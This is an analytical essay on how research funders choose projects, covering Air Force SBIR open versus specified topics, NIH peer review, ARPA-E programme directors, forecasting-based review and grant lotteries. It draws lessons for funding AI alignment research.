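Y is 1 if the firm later achieved a given outcome, such as a patent, and 0 otherwise. A is 1 for winners, and O is 1 for open competitions. R⁺ and R⁻ are the firm's rank above or below the cutoff, and S is its score. X stands for firm characteristics, such as age, and appears in only some versions. α is the constant, τ gives each topic its own baseline, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained.

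The rank terms allow the chance of success to rise or fall steadily as scores improve, and the β terms measure any jump at the cutoff. So β₁ is the effect of winning a specified award, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. Firms near the cutoff get more weight. Each firm's weight is 1 − |rank| ÷ (the largest |rank| in its topic + 0.01), so a firm with half the largest |rank| has about half the weight of one at the cutoff.

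The method would fail if an official could push a favoured firm over the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no sign of this. Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff, and none of the 11 pre-award characteristics they checked changed abruptly there. Applicants' rankings also often differed between criteria. About 81% of applicants either lost despite outscoring a winner on one criterion or won despite scoring below a loser on one, so a single evaluator would have found it hard to rig the result.

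### What the awards changed

The effects in the table are in percentage points. The second column gives the share of all firms, both winners and losers, that achieved each outcome.

| Later outcome | Share of firms | Effect of a specified award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
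| Patent of above-average originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

An open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital by about 12 and of a patent by 8.9. Specified awards had no positive effect on any of these, but they did make firms more likely to win further awards of the same kind. The defence department regards such repeat awards as a failure because the armed forces can use an SBIR technology only through a separate contract. Specified awards also had no benefit before open calls began in 2018, so their lack of effect was not just a result of open calls drawing away the good ideas.

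The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The two kinds of award differ by 20 points in their effect on military contracts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39. When Howell and colleagues used all 21,365 proposals since 2003, the effect of an open award on military contracts fell to 7.4 points, while the effects on venture capital and patents stayed close to those in the table. The tendency of specified awards to lead to more specified awards shrank to about 3 points. An earlier draft, which they summarised for the Cato Institute, put the effect of an open award on venture capital at only 5.4 points.

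The choice of outcomes may also favour open awards. Firms that already have a commercial product are well placed to get venture capital and patents, while a firm that develops a new aircraft coating may do exactly what the Air Force asked and get neither. Military contracts are a fairer measure, but the study counts any contract above $50,000, whatever the technology. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Howell and colleagues accept that specified topics may have benefits they could not observe, and they do not recommend a complete switch to open competitions. But they estimate that an extra open competition is worth about $1 million to the defence department after costs, and an extra specified one about $1,000.

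Success stories add little to this evidence. The arms company Anduril got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril already had venture capital and would probably have won Pentagon contracts without the $50,000 award.

### Openness or different applicants

Applicants to the open competition were more likely than applicants to specified topics to have already raised venture capital (9.7% compared with 2.3%) and to be based around San Francisco, Boston or New York. Awards may do more for firms like these, in which case the Air Force could have kept writing the topics itself and invited such start-ups to apply. Howell and colleagues tested this possibility in three ways.

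Adding each firm's age, size and field of technology to the equation reduced the advantage of an open award over a specified one only slightly, from 20.0 to 18.6 points for military contracts and from 12.4 to 10.9 for venture capital. Splitting the sample showed that the advantage in contracts came from the older and larger firms, not from start-ups.

Among firms with more than about five employees, a specified award appears to cut the chance of a later contract by 31 percentage points, which is hard to believe of a $150,000 grant, while an open award appears to raise it by only 6. Among smaller firms, specified awards do slightly better than open ones. These subsamples are too small to be strong evidence, but they suggest that part of the overall gap comes from implausibly negative estimates for specified awards rather than from any benefit of open awards.

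Howell and colleagues next compared specified topics with one another, since some were looser than others. To measure looseness, they turned each proposal's abstract into a list of numbers that represents its wording, then calculated how close it was to the average for its topic. A topic counted as looser if closeness varied a lot, because firms had then read it in many different ways. They compared the loosest third of topics with the rest, using 19,494 proposals going back to 2003. Winning raised the chance of a later patent by 7.4 percentage points more in the looser topics than in the others, and the chance of a highly cited patent by 6.4 points more. The effect of winning on venture capital did not clearly differ between the two groups.

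Applicants to looser and narrower topics had very similar backgrounds, so the patent advantage of looser topics is good evidence that breadth itself matters. But the advantage is a modest 5.8 points after controls for firm and technology, and most of it offsets a negative effect of winning in a narrow topic. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that winners in looser topics ended up roughly where they would have been without an award.

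The most convincing test covers 507 firms that had already applied for specified awards before 2018 and later entered the open competition. Specified awards had no measurable effect on these firms, but an open award raised their chance of a military contract by 16.4 percentage points and of a patent by 11.2. The effect on venture capital was only about 6 points and could be due to chance.

The earlier draft also compared open awards with specified topics for which the Air Force had used faster contracts and more outreach to start-up hubs. These topics drew firms much like the open applicants, but open awards still had significantly larger effects. So different applicants can't explain the whole result, though they may explain a good part of it. In Howell and colleagues' worst case, unmeasured differences between firms would account for about half of open awards' advantage in contracts and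 venture capital.

### Would it work without a market?

Howell and colleagues think open awards worked because firms knew of uses for their technology that the Air Force had never considered. A firm with a commercial product could spend three months showing that the military had a use for it, then tell investors it had a very large potential customer. This gave both the firm and its investors a reason to spend more. A firm with a specified award was building something that perhaps only the Air Force wanted, and its obvious next step was to apply for another award.

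This result casts doubt on Azoulay and Li's rule that a funder should choose the topic when it knows what output it wants and can specify it. The Air Force seems to be such a funder, since it buys what it asks for, yet its specified topics had no measurable benefit. A customer can know what it needs but know little about what others can build. A government institute that wants tests for dangerous AI abilities could make the same mistake by specifying the tests in too much detail.

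The argument about knowledge applies well to AI safety. Researchers have unpublished results and half-finished methods that no funder could list in a call, and people in neighbouring fields such as computer security may have tools not yet tried on AI models. The argument about incentives applies much less well. A $50,000 award could change a firm's plans because it could lead to far larger sums, starting with a second-stage award that averages about $830,000. Most alignment research has no buyer to provide that later money. Howell and colleagues also found that the advantage of open awards in military contracts was larger among firms outside aerospace and defence (16.4 points, compared with 9.4 in the equivalent full sample), as we would expect if a second market helps. Companies may pay for software that monitors their AI systems, but nobody is likely to buy a theory of how future systems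 will form goals.

On the other hand, a grant makes more difference to whether research happens when nobody else will pay for it. Azoulay and Li cite a study of George Soros's grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, made shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed and public support for science nearly disappeared. The grants more than doubled publications at the margin and led scientists to stay in science, without investors or procurement contracts. Open calls for safety research could therefore do a lot of good, but mostly for a different reason than in the Air Force. The 11.4 points can't be used to estimate how much good they would do.

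Open calls also encourage applicants to relabel ordinary work as relevant. Winners of open Air Force awards had to look for someone in the service who might buy their product, and a firm with nothing useful would struggle to find one. A foundation that accepts any proposal relevant to AI safety will probably receive ordinary machine-learning projects with a paragraph about safety added. Its reviewers have to identify these projects themselves because there is usually no buyer to do so.

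Few alignment funders would write a topic as narrow as the one on silver paint. A call that names an area such as interpretability is closer to the US energy department's SBIR topics, one of which was "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies". These are also specified calls, and the programme's early-stage awards roughly doubled firms' chances of raising venture capital. Howell and colleagues suggest that the energy department did better than the Air Force because its topics are broader and more of its winners are new. In 2019 about half of its awardees had won nothing in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the defence department. The Air Force study is therefore strong evidence against specifying the product, but only weak evidence against naming an area.

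### What it costs to move scientists to a new topic

Specifying a research area costs funders extra because researchers have to be willing to work on it. The NIH, the main US funder of medical research, sets money aside for named subjects in calls known as "requests for applications". Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much funding it takes to get a scientist to change research direction.

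Myers first measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using a US National Library of Medicine algorithm that treats two documents as similar when both make heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere. Myers then examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers modeled the decision to apply as depending on the money on offer, the similarity of the call to the scientist's work, and the number of competitors the scientist could expect.

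Nobody can observe what scientists expected, so Myers estimated it. The model predicts each scientist's chance of applying from the features of the call and the scientist's own closeness to it, then adds up the chances of all the others. With competition held fixed, the trade-off between money and distance is

elasticity = (effect of money on the value of applying) ÷ (effect of similarity on the value of applying)

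If similarity matters much more than money, this number is small, and a funder has to pay a lot for a small change of direction. Myers found that the number is small. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces an abstract of the 2018 draft, which put this at an extra $1 million a year.

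One standard deviation is a small difference. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Most people who respond to a call are therefore already working close to its subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity affected a scientist's decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

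Myers's estimate may be too high because NIH staff don't choose subjects at random. They use these calls to fill gaps, and scientists may have avoided a subject because it was dull or unpromising, not because it was far from their own work. The estimate could then reflect their dislike of the subject rather than the difficulty of moving to it.

The costs of switching subjects would also be different in AI safety. A single piece of equipment in a biology laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for another subject, whereas a machine-learning researcher can use the same computers for almost anything. But the researcher's main alternative may be a well-paid job at an AI company, so even a larger grant might not be enough to attract them. In both fields, it helps to target people who have less to give up. Azoulay and Li conclude from Myers's work that funding new areas would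 be cheaper if the money went to younger scientists, whose interests are more flexible.

The published abstract of Myers's paper concludes that the high costs of specified calls may be more than offset, because more productive scientists apply for targeted grants. The evidence for this is less firm than the evidence on the cost of moving. The 2018 draft described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as about equal. In the published appendix, targeted and open grants do not differ significantly in their effect on the prestige of the journals where scientists publish. With the fullest controls, both raise it by about 7%.

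### Letting scientists redirect themselves

If scientists are so expensive to redirect, a funder could pick good ones and let them decide what to study, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. The institute is fairly lenient when it first reviews its investigators, and mainly considers whether they have used their freedom to branch out.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether this leads to more original work. Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog, describes the samples. The researchers selected 73 life scientists whom the institute had appointed from 1993 to 1995 and tracked their work through 2006. The comparison groups held NIH grants: 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes, and 92 with MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects. The researchers counted papers that reached the top 5% and top 1%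 of their fields by citations, and used how often scientists began using new keywords to detect changes of direction.

The widely quoted result is that the institute's money made scientists 96% more likely to produce breakthrough work. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science funding, calls this "perhaps too good to be true" and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a small elite. The study has no cutoff like the Air Force's, so it compares the institute's investigators with NIH scientists who had similar records. But the institute tries to appoint people who are about to do their best work, and its judges may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show. Its investigators also got both patience and the freedom to change subject, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from that freedom.

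The result is also harder to apply to alignment because the institute chose people with long records in a mature science, and many alignment researchers are too new to have such records. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists need a funder to tell them where to look. When these scientists had secure money and permission to fail, they seem to have moved into new subjects without a call.

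### The case for naming a neglected field

Open calls and free investigators both let researchers choose the area, and researchers may all neglect the same one. Better reviewing doesn't help then, because reviewers can't fund a proposal that nobody has written. The formula for the gain from selection is also limited to the proposals received. It gives the gain over their average, and a specified call can change which proposals are submitted.

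The need to start work in neglected fields is one of the NIH's main reasons for targeted calls. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, wrote that his institute used them to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". He also wanted to support risky work that might do badly in ordinary peer review, and programmes whose parts would not come together from separate applications. The NIH also issues targeted calls because members of Congress regularly ask for research on particular diseases. But Myers found that staff rarely limit a call to one subject. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, for example, they asked for a vaccine as part of a much wider call for defences against dangerous microbes.

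Azoulay and Li give genetics as an example of a field that a funder helped to build. In 1958 the NIH set up a separate review panel for genetics, whose members also organised symposia and published volumes on the field's methods and standards. Within 20 years, applications had grown about tenfold. Genetics might well have grown quickly anyway, since Watson and Crick had published the structure of DNA five years before the panel began. Researchers also tend to apply where there is money, so the number of applications doesn't measure the quality of the research. But the panel showed newcomers what competent work looked like, which a call alone can't do. A neglected part of alignment might need the same help, because a researcher from another field can't easily tell which results would count as progress.

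The main difficulty with specified calls is telling a neglected field from a dead end. Azoulay and Li point out that an area may be empty because it lacks money or because it lacks opportunities, and that each can lead to the other, since funders avoid areas that make no progress and areas make no progress without funding. A shortage of proposals is therefore a poor reason to name an area in a call. A better reason would be that a specific obstacle has kept people out, such as reviewers who all favour a rival theory, as may have happened with Alzheimer's disease.

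If Myers is right, specified calls also cost the most in neglected fields, because few scientists already work on related problems. A funder could reduce the cost by looking for people with the closest existing skills. Specialists in program verification would need to change direction less than most researchers to work on mathematical proofs about AI systems, and students have little existing work to leave behind. The funder can also specify the problem and leave the solution open. For example, it could ask for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't check, and researchers could still propose a method it had never heard of.

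## Reviewers' scores compared with a programme manager's judgement

Most public funders ask outside experts to score proposals, then fund them in order of score. ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, also collects these scores but lets a programme manager overrule them, so researchers can use its files to compare reviewers' and managers' judgements of the same proposals.

### How a panel scores a proposal

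Most of the evidence on peer review comes from the NIH, particularly from the R01, its standard grant, which funds a single project for up to five years. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes how applications are reviewed. Three reviewers read each application closely and give it preliminary scores. A panel of scientists from the field then meets and usually discusses only the better-scoring half.

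NIH reviewers consider five criteria: the importance of the problem, the investigators, the innovation, the approach and the research environment. After the discussion, each panel member gives the application an overall score from 1 (best) to 9. The final score is the mean of these scores multiplied by ten, so it runs from 10 to 90, as *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* explains. The NIH converts it to a percentile, the share of the panel's applications that scored as well or better. An advisory council then considers how the project fits the priorities of the institute that would fund it.

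Institutes mostly fund applications in order of percentile until the money runs out, but staff use some discretion. In 2007 and 2008, institutes funded 17.4% of 39,337 new applications, including about 95% of those in the top tenth and 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles. About 15% of the awards went to applications that a strict ranking would have rejected.

### How well the scores predict results

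The largest study of these scores is by Li and Agha (2015), reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They counted the papers, citations and patents that came from each of 137,215 R01 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers therefore seem to notice something that an applicant's CV doesn't show.

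Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in results. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 334 produced no citations.

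The two results are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43 citations. The standard deviation was 574. A difference of 43 is easy to detect across 137,000 grants, but it barely helps predict which of two grants will do better.

Neither study reports the predictive validity a funder needs, which is the correlation between scores and outcomes across all applications, including those it turned down. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate the problem with a wartime-style aptitude test for pilots. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64 among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. A funder that selects the top-scoring applications likewise removes most of the variation in scores, so the remaining differences can't predict much.

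A standard correction gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Let r be the correlation among the selected applications, and u the standard deviation of their scores divided by that of the whole pool. If the score predicts equally well all the way down the ranking,

correlation in the whole pool = r ÷ √(u² + r²(1 − u²))

Fang and colleagues report an r² of 0.0078, so r is about 0.09. In a normally distributed pool, u for the top fifth is about 0.47 and the corrected correlation is about 0.19, close to the 0.2 in the earlier examples.

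I would not rely on the second decimal place, because the assumption behind the correction is doubtful. Li and Agha found that scores predicted best among the very top applications. An application with the best score was expected to produce about twice as many papers in the top 0.1% as one at the 10th percentile, but there was almost no difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Few people doubt that reviewers can spot a seriously flawed proposal, but most of those proposals never enter the data.

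Lindner and Nakamura also point out that NIH staff negotiate with applicants after the review, and cut budgets and shorten projects most for the worse-scoring applications. Staff may even get a weak experiment fixed or dropped. The project that goes ahead then differs from the one the reviewers scored. Both men worked for the NIH office that organises most of these reviews, so they had a reason to resist the conclusion that its scores predict little. But they are right that a proper test would have to fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, and nobody had done that.

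*Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) followed 668 young biologists who applied for a European fellowship in 1998, including the 538 who were unsuccessful. Comparing winners with rejected applicants only partly tests the committee's judgement. If the winners publish more, the committee may have chosen well, or the fellowship may have given them two good years in a laboratory.

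### The penalty for novelty

Even a score that predicts average results might be biased against unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in a real grant competition at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

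The clearest result is that reviewers whose own papers were furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about one point higher, on a ten-point scale, than those whose papers were closest. Boudreau and colleagues measured this distance using medical keywords. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so distance must have caused the difference, probably because experts see more of the flaws.

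This could matter a good deal in alignment research. An interpretability specialist may mark down an interpretability proposal for faults they would miss in a proposal about formal proof. A panel that scores several research directions together would then disadvantage whichever direction had the most specialists on the panel. The fear with a Delphi panel was the opposite, that specialists would overrate their own field. Both could be true, since specialists can think highly of their field and still score individual proposals in it harshly.

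The evidence on novelty is weaker. Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. With controls for the topic, the applicant's record and the form of the proposal, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for the lower scores, and at the lower end a little more novelty raised the score. But nobody can assign novelty at random, and the estimate uses only the 689 scores for which the controls were available. Without controls, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point and could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that very novel proposals may really be worse on average.

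Later studies, reviewed in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2026), mostly point the same way but report smaller penalties. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score. The overall success rate was 21.4%, so novel proposals lost about one award in twelve. At the NIH, grants that had funded riskier science in their first term were 4% to 9.5% less likely to be renewed. The European Research Council, which set out to fund risky work, was less likely to choose applicants with a record of highly novel papers, especially young applicants outside the top institutions.

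The Danish result suggests that the penalty on novel proposals may arise when the panel meets, rather than when reviewers read the proposals. A sceptic can find more to object to in a novel proposal, and a panel that has to agree tends to choose something nobody objects to. Franzoni and Veugelers add that novelty isn't the goal. Papers that combine distant fields are more likely to be highly cited but also more likely to be ignored, so removing the penalty would mean funding more failures along with any breakthroughs.

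### What ARPA-E's programme managers chose

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied ARPA-E, where one person can ignore the reviewers' scores. That person is the programme manager, whom the agency calls a programme director, and who designs a programme around a technical target and later steers the projects. Applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact, technical merit, team and management plan, and applicants can reply to the comments. The programme director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

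Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, which had an average of three reviews each. Directors selected 31% of them. Among proposals to the same programme, one more point of average score raised the chance of selection by 19 percentage points. Selecting strictly by average score would have raised it by about 47 percentage points. The average score explained only 13% of the variation in directors' choices.

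Goldstein and Kearney then counted the funded projects that would have missed an ordinary score cutoff. In a programme on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, the director funded nine of 74 proposals, so they set the cutoff at the ninth-highest average score. Of 165 completed projects, worth $393 million in total, 55% had scored below their programme's cutoff. The figure would have been zero if directors had followed the scores strictly and about 69% if they had ignored them.

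The directors still mostly agreed with the typical reviewer, but they gave some extra weight to an enthusiastic one. When Goldstein and Kearney put each proposal's highest and lowest scores into the same equation, an extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest made no clear difference. When they added the median score, the effect of the highest score fell to about 6 percentage points and was only marginally significant.

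Programme managers also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even among those with the same average score. Goldstein and Kearney checked 15 words, and "creative" appeared in only 2% of reviews, so this preference may be a coincidence.

Interviews with the agency's staff suggest better reasons for departing from the scores. Directors discounted a low mark from someone outside the field, or from a reviewer known to be harsh. They also wanted a mix of technical approaches. The battery programme, for instance, paid for new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. The typical reviewer read only six proposals, so could not have known that the programme already had enough projects taking one approach.

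### Why equal results don't settle the question

The projects below the cutoff did about as well as the others on early measures. The table shows the difference after controlling for programme, organisation type and award size. The last column is calculated from the standard errors that Goldstein and Kearney report.

| Early result | Share of all projects | Difference for projects below the cutoff (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
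|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement, such as private funding or a new company | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |

The ranges are wide enough that either group could have a large advantage. One of the other comparisons went against the directors, as projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. But Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 such comparisons, and one or two would probably stand out by chance.

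The main problem is that directors chose both groups, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Suppose a director gives each proposal a private score out of 5, adds it to the reviewers' score, and funds anything that reaches 8. A proposal with 3 from the reviewers needs a 5 from the director, and one with 5 from the reviewers needs only a 3. Both projects should turn out equally well if the two judgements are equally good, but also if neither is worth anything. Equal results are therefore consistent with a director whose judgement is excellent, useless or somewhere in between.

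Testing whether directors choose better than reviewers would require following the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, and preferably funding some of them. Goldstein and Kearney had no data on what became of rejected proposals, and they say the directors' projects might have done better than, worse than or as well as the ones a panel would have chosen. The outcomes were also early, since the oldest project had begun about six years before the data ended and ARPA-E exists to change the energy system over decades. A bias towards risky projects would show up mainly in a few late successes. Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

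The data support only the more limited claim that a manager can depart from the scores in half of all cases without an obvious collapse in early output. An alignment funder that hires such a manager gets someone who can assemble a varied set of projects, which a panel scoring one proposal at a time cannot do. But it shouldn't expect the manager to be good at picking out a strong proposal that only one reviewer loves. Among the rejected machine-learning papers that Wang studied, choosing those with a single supportive reviewer would have worked no better than choosing at random.

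### Other funders that let staff decide

Results from elsewhere are mixed. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data were funded despite percentiles worse than 50, presumably because NIH staff made an exception for them. These grants did better than their scores would suggest, but staff made such exceptions very rarely and may have improved the projects before funding them.

US postdoctoral awards are a counterexample, because peer review identified later success more often than staff discretion did. But these awards mostly depend on predicting a person's career. An ARPA-E director judges whether a plan would help reach a target the director wrote, and probably knows more about that than a panel does.

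Discretion may also make favouritism easier. Reviewers and panels have biases of their own, and administrative discretion complicates these, according to *Negotiating science funding*, a study of grants in Kazakhstan. Alignment is a small field, so a programme manager will know many of the applicants and may have worked with some. When a director has a conflict of interest, ARPA-E hands the proposal to another director. This is harder to arrange at a foundation where only one or two people understand the subject.

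Staff who have the power to decide may rarely use it. From 1990 to 2006 the US National Science Foundation allowed its programme officers to make small exploratory grants without outside review. The Good Science Project, which publishes a newsletter on science funding, reports that officers could have spent up to 5% of the agency's budget this way but spent about 0.6%. An evaluation based on citations, interviews and a survey found the grants highly successful at producing transformative results. They may have succeeded partly because officers made so few of them and kept them for the proposals they were surest of.

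A successor scheme, EAGER, began in 2009. Five years later it was spending about a fifth of what some senior officials wanted, and in 2021 it made fewer awards than in any year since 2010. Officers were apparently uneasy about skipping peer review, which everyone around them regarded as the mark of proper science. The Good Science Project thinks an officer can be put off just by a colleague asking whether it was wise to leave out the reviewers, or even by imagining the question.

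ARPA-E avoids some of this because its directors serve three-year terms and have no long career at the agency to protect. The agency's leaders also expect them to take risks. An alignment funder that gives permanent staff a new discretionary fund, and changes nothing else, is more likely to repeat the National Science Foundation's experience.

### Asking reviewers for probabilities

Part of the problem with panels may be the question they have to answer. A reviewer who has to rate a project's impact from 1 to 6, and thinks it has a small chance of a breakthrough, will probably give it a low score because it will probably fail. A safe project with a modest aim gets the same low score, so the funder can't tell the two apart.

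In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin describe a way to keep the two judgements separate. They developed the method at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, with Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their pilot covered life-science proposals for "focused research organisations", non-profit bodies set up to solve one well-defined problem. Staff and applicants agreed on two concrete outcomes for each proposal. Reviewers then estimated the probability of each outcome if the proposal were funded, and rated the outcome's scientific and social value.

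When the second outcome builds on the first and its value includes the first, the expected value of a project is

expected value = u₁ × P₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × P₂

where u is the value of an outcome and P its probability. Take an invented alignment project. Its first milestone, worth 8, is a method that finds planted deception in small models, and reviewers give it a 60% chance. The second, worth 100, is for the method to work on the most capable models, and they give that 5%. The expected value is 8 × 0.6 + 92 × 0.05 = 9.4. Almost half of it comes from the outcome that will almost certainly not happen.

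Wu and Dworkin also suggest asking how likely the outcome would be without the grant and subtracting that expected value, so that the funder counts only what its grant adds. They left this question out of the pilot because they assumed that nobody else would pay for the work.

Reviewers rate value from 1 to 10, and each extra point represents a doubling of impact, because a few projects matter far more than the rest. Taken literally, however, the published formulas multiply the probability by the rating instead of by the impact it represents. A project with a 10% chance of a 10 then scores 1, and one with a 50% chance of a 4 scores 2, so the safer project ranks higher. Measured by impact, the riskier project is worth 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102, and the safer one 0.5 × 16, or 8. A funder that used the formulas without converting the ratings would bring back the bias towards safe projects that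 it was trying to remove.

The main advantage of this approach is that the funder can check the forecasts once a project ends and learn which reviewers forecast well. Wu and Dworkin planned to have a panel of experts judge the impact afterwards, but their paper sets out a method and has no results yet on whether reviewers forecast well. The approach also suits some alignment work much better than the rest. People can forecast, and later check, whether a project finds 80% of the flaws that another team has planted, but an advance in the theory of how goals form in a neural network is hard to define beforehand. Wu and Dworkin note that the method is also harder to apply when researchers are free to change their plans.

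### Lotteries

If scores can't separate good proposals from one another, a funder could choose among them by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH should do this with the best fifth of applications. According to the formula for the gain from selection, with a correlation of 0.2, funding the top tenth by score gains 0.35 standard deviations over a random draw from the whole pool. Drawing the same number of awards from the top fifth gains 0.28. The funder loses 0.07 standard deviations by using the lottery, but saves its panel a lot of argument over small differences.

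Scores seem to be most informative at the very top, but that calculation treats them as equally informative throughout. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, grants with a percentile of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. A sensible lottery would fund those few outright and draw from the next group.

Several funders already use partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted one for its Explorer Grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy draw lots to choose among proposals that pass a quality bar or to break ties. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the effects are still being tested. In simulations, "golden tickets", which let each panel member rescue one proposal, reduced the penalty for novelty, and lotteries did so in some cases. This doesn't contradict Wang's result, because Wang measured later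 citations and the simulations looked at which proposals were selected.

A lottery would also produce evidence that nearly every study in this area lacks. Winners and losers chosen by chance are alike on average, so a funder that tracks both can see what its money changed. If the draw covers a wide range of scores, the funder can also see whether the higher-scoring winners did better. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 between scores and outcomes from zero with reasonable confidence takes about 190 completed projects. One funder could need a long time to reach that number, so several alignment funders would probably have to agree on a common outcome measure and pool their records.

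## How DARPA-style managed portfolios work

At DARPA and ARPA-E, a programme manager chooses projects and also decides which problem the programme will address, how to measure success, and which projects to expand, redirect or stop. DARPA has about 100 managers and spends some $3 billion a year on outside research, according to Azoulay and colleagues. ARPA-E is much smaller, with 16 programme directors and a budget of $291 million in 2016, but it has given researchers access to its internal records, so most of the evidence on how the model works comes from energy programmes.

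### One programme from start to finish

In 2010 ARPA-E started GRIDS, a programme to develop cheap storage for the electricity grid, mostly batteries. Its director was Mark Johnson.

ARPA-E finds its directors mainly by word of mouth and can pay them more than civil service rules would allow. They serve for three years, while DARPA's managers serve for three to five. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the most thorough review of the agency, reports that all 32 directors it studied had research doctorates. Several had joined because of the money they would control, which let them support roughly 20 projects at once, compared with two or three at even the largest venture capital firm.

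A new director looks for "white space", meaning promising technologies that neither companies nor other public funders are developing. One early director spent six months asking people across the energy industry about gaps in research on power grids. Directors also ask colleagues in the energy department whether anyone is already working on an idea. Two people from the agency told the National Academies that it is a good sign if the response is a blank stare or a claim that the idea will never work.

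GRIDS addressed a gap created by sudden changes in wind and solar output. *Gridscale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage (GRIDS) Program* (Johnson, 2010) gave the examples of solar power in Arizona that changed by 80% in five minutes and wind power in Oregon that changed by a gigawatt in an hour. Operators have to match supply to demand constantly, because the grid can store very little energy. The main existing storage method, pumping water uphill and later releasing it through turbines, works only in a few places.

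Johnson wanted storage that was as cheap as pumped water but could be built anywhere. ARPA-E set a target investment cost below $100 per kilowatt-hour, which meant making new technologies two to five times cheaper. Unlike the Air Force's narrow topics, the call left the method open, so applicants could propose batteries, flywheels, compressed air or anything else that might reach the target.

Before opening a call, a director discusses the idea with researchers and companies at a workshop, then defends it in front of the other directors. This can take up to 18 months, half of a three-year term, so most directors create only one programme.

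GRIDS supported 12 projects at universities, small firms and large companies. Some teams built 20-kilowatt prototypes, while others tested a single component. ARPA-E's *GRIDS Grid-Scale Renewable Energy Storage Program* (2012) gives the total investment as $27.7 million, but the National Academies list $34.0 million by October 2016. The agency may have expanded some projects in between.

The director chooses the teams and does not have to follow reviewers' scores. The agency then negotiates milestones with each team, working backwards from the final goal. Researchers tend to suggest milestones they expect to meet, and the agency pushes for harder ones. Early in the second year there is usually a "go/no-go" milestone, a yes-or-no test that helps decide whether the project continues.

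The director reviews each project every quarter and rates it green if it is on track, yellow if it is behind but can recover, and red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover. Including site visits, a team may deal with the agency eight to ten times a year. The National Academies recommended cutting the paperwork.

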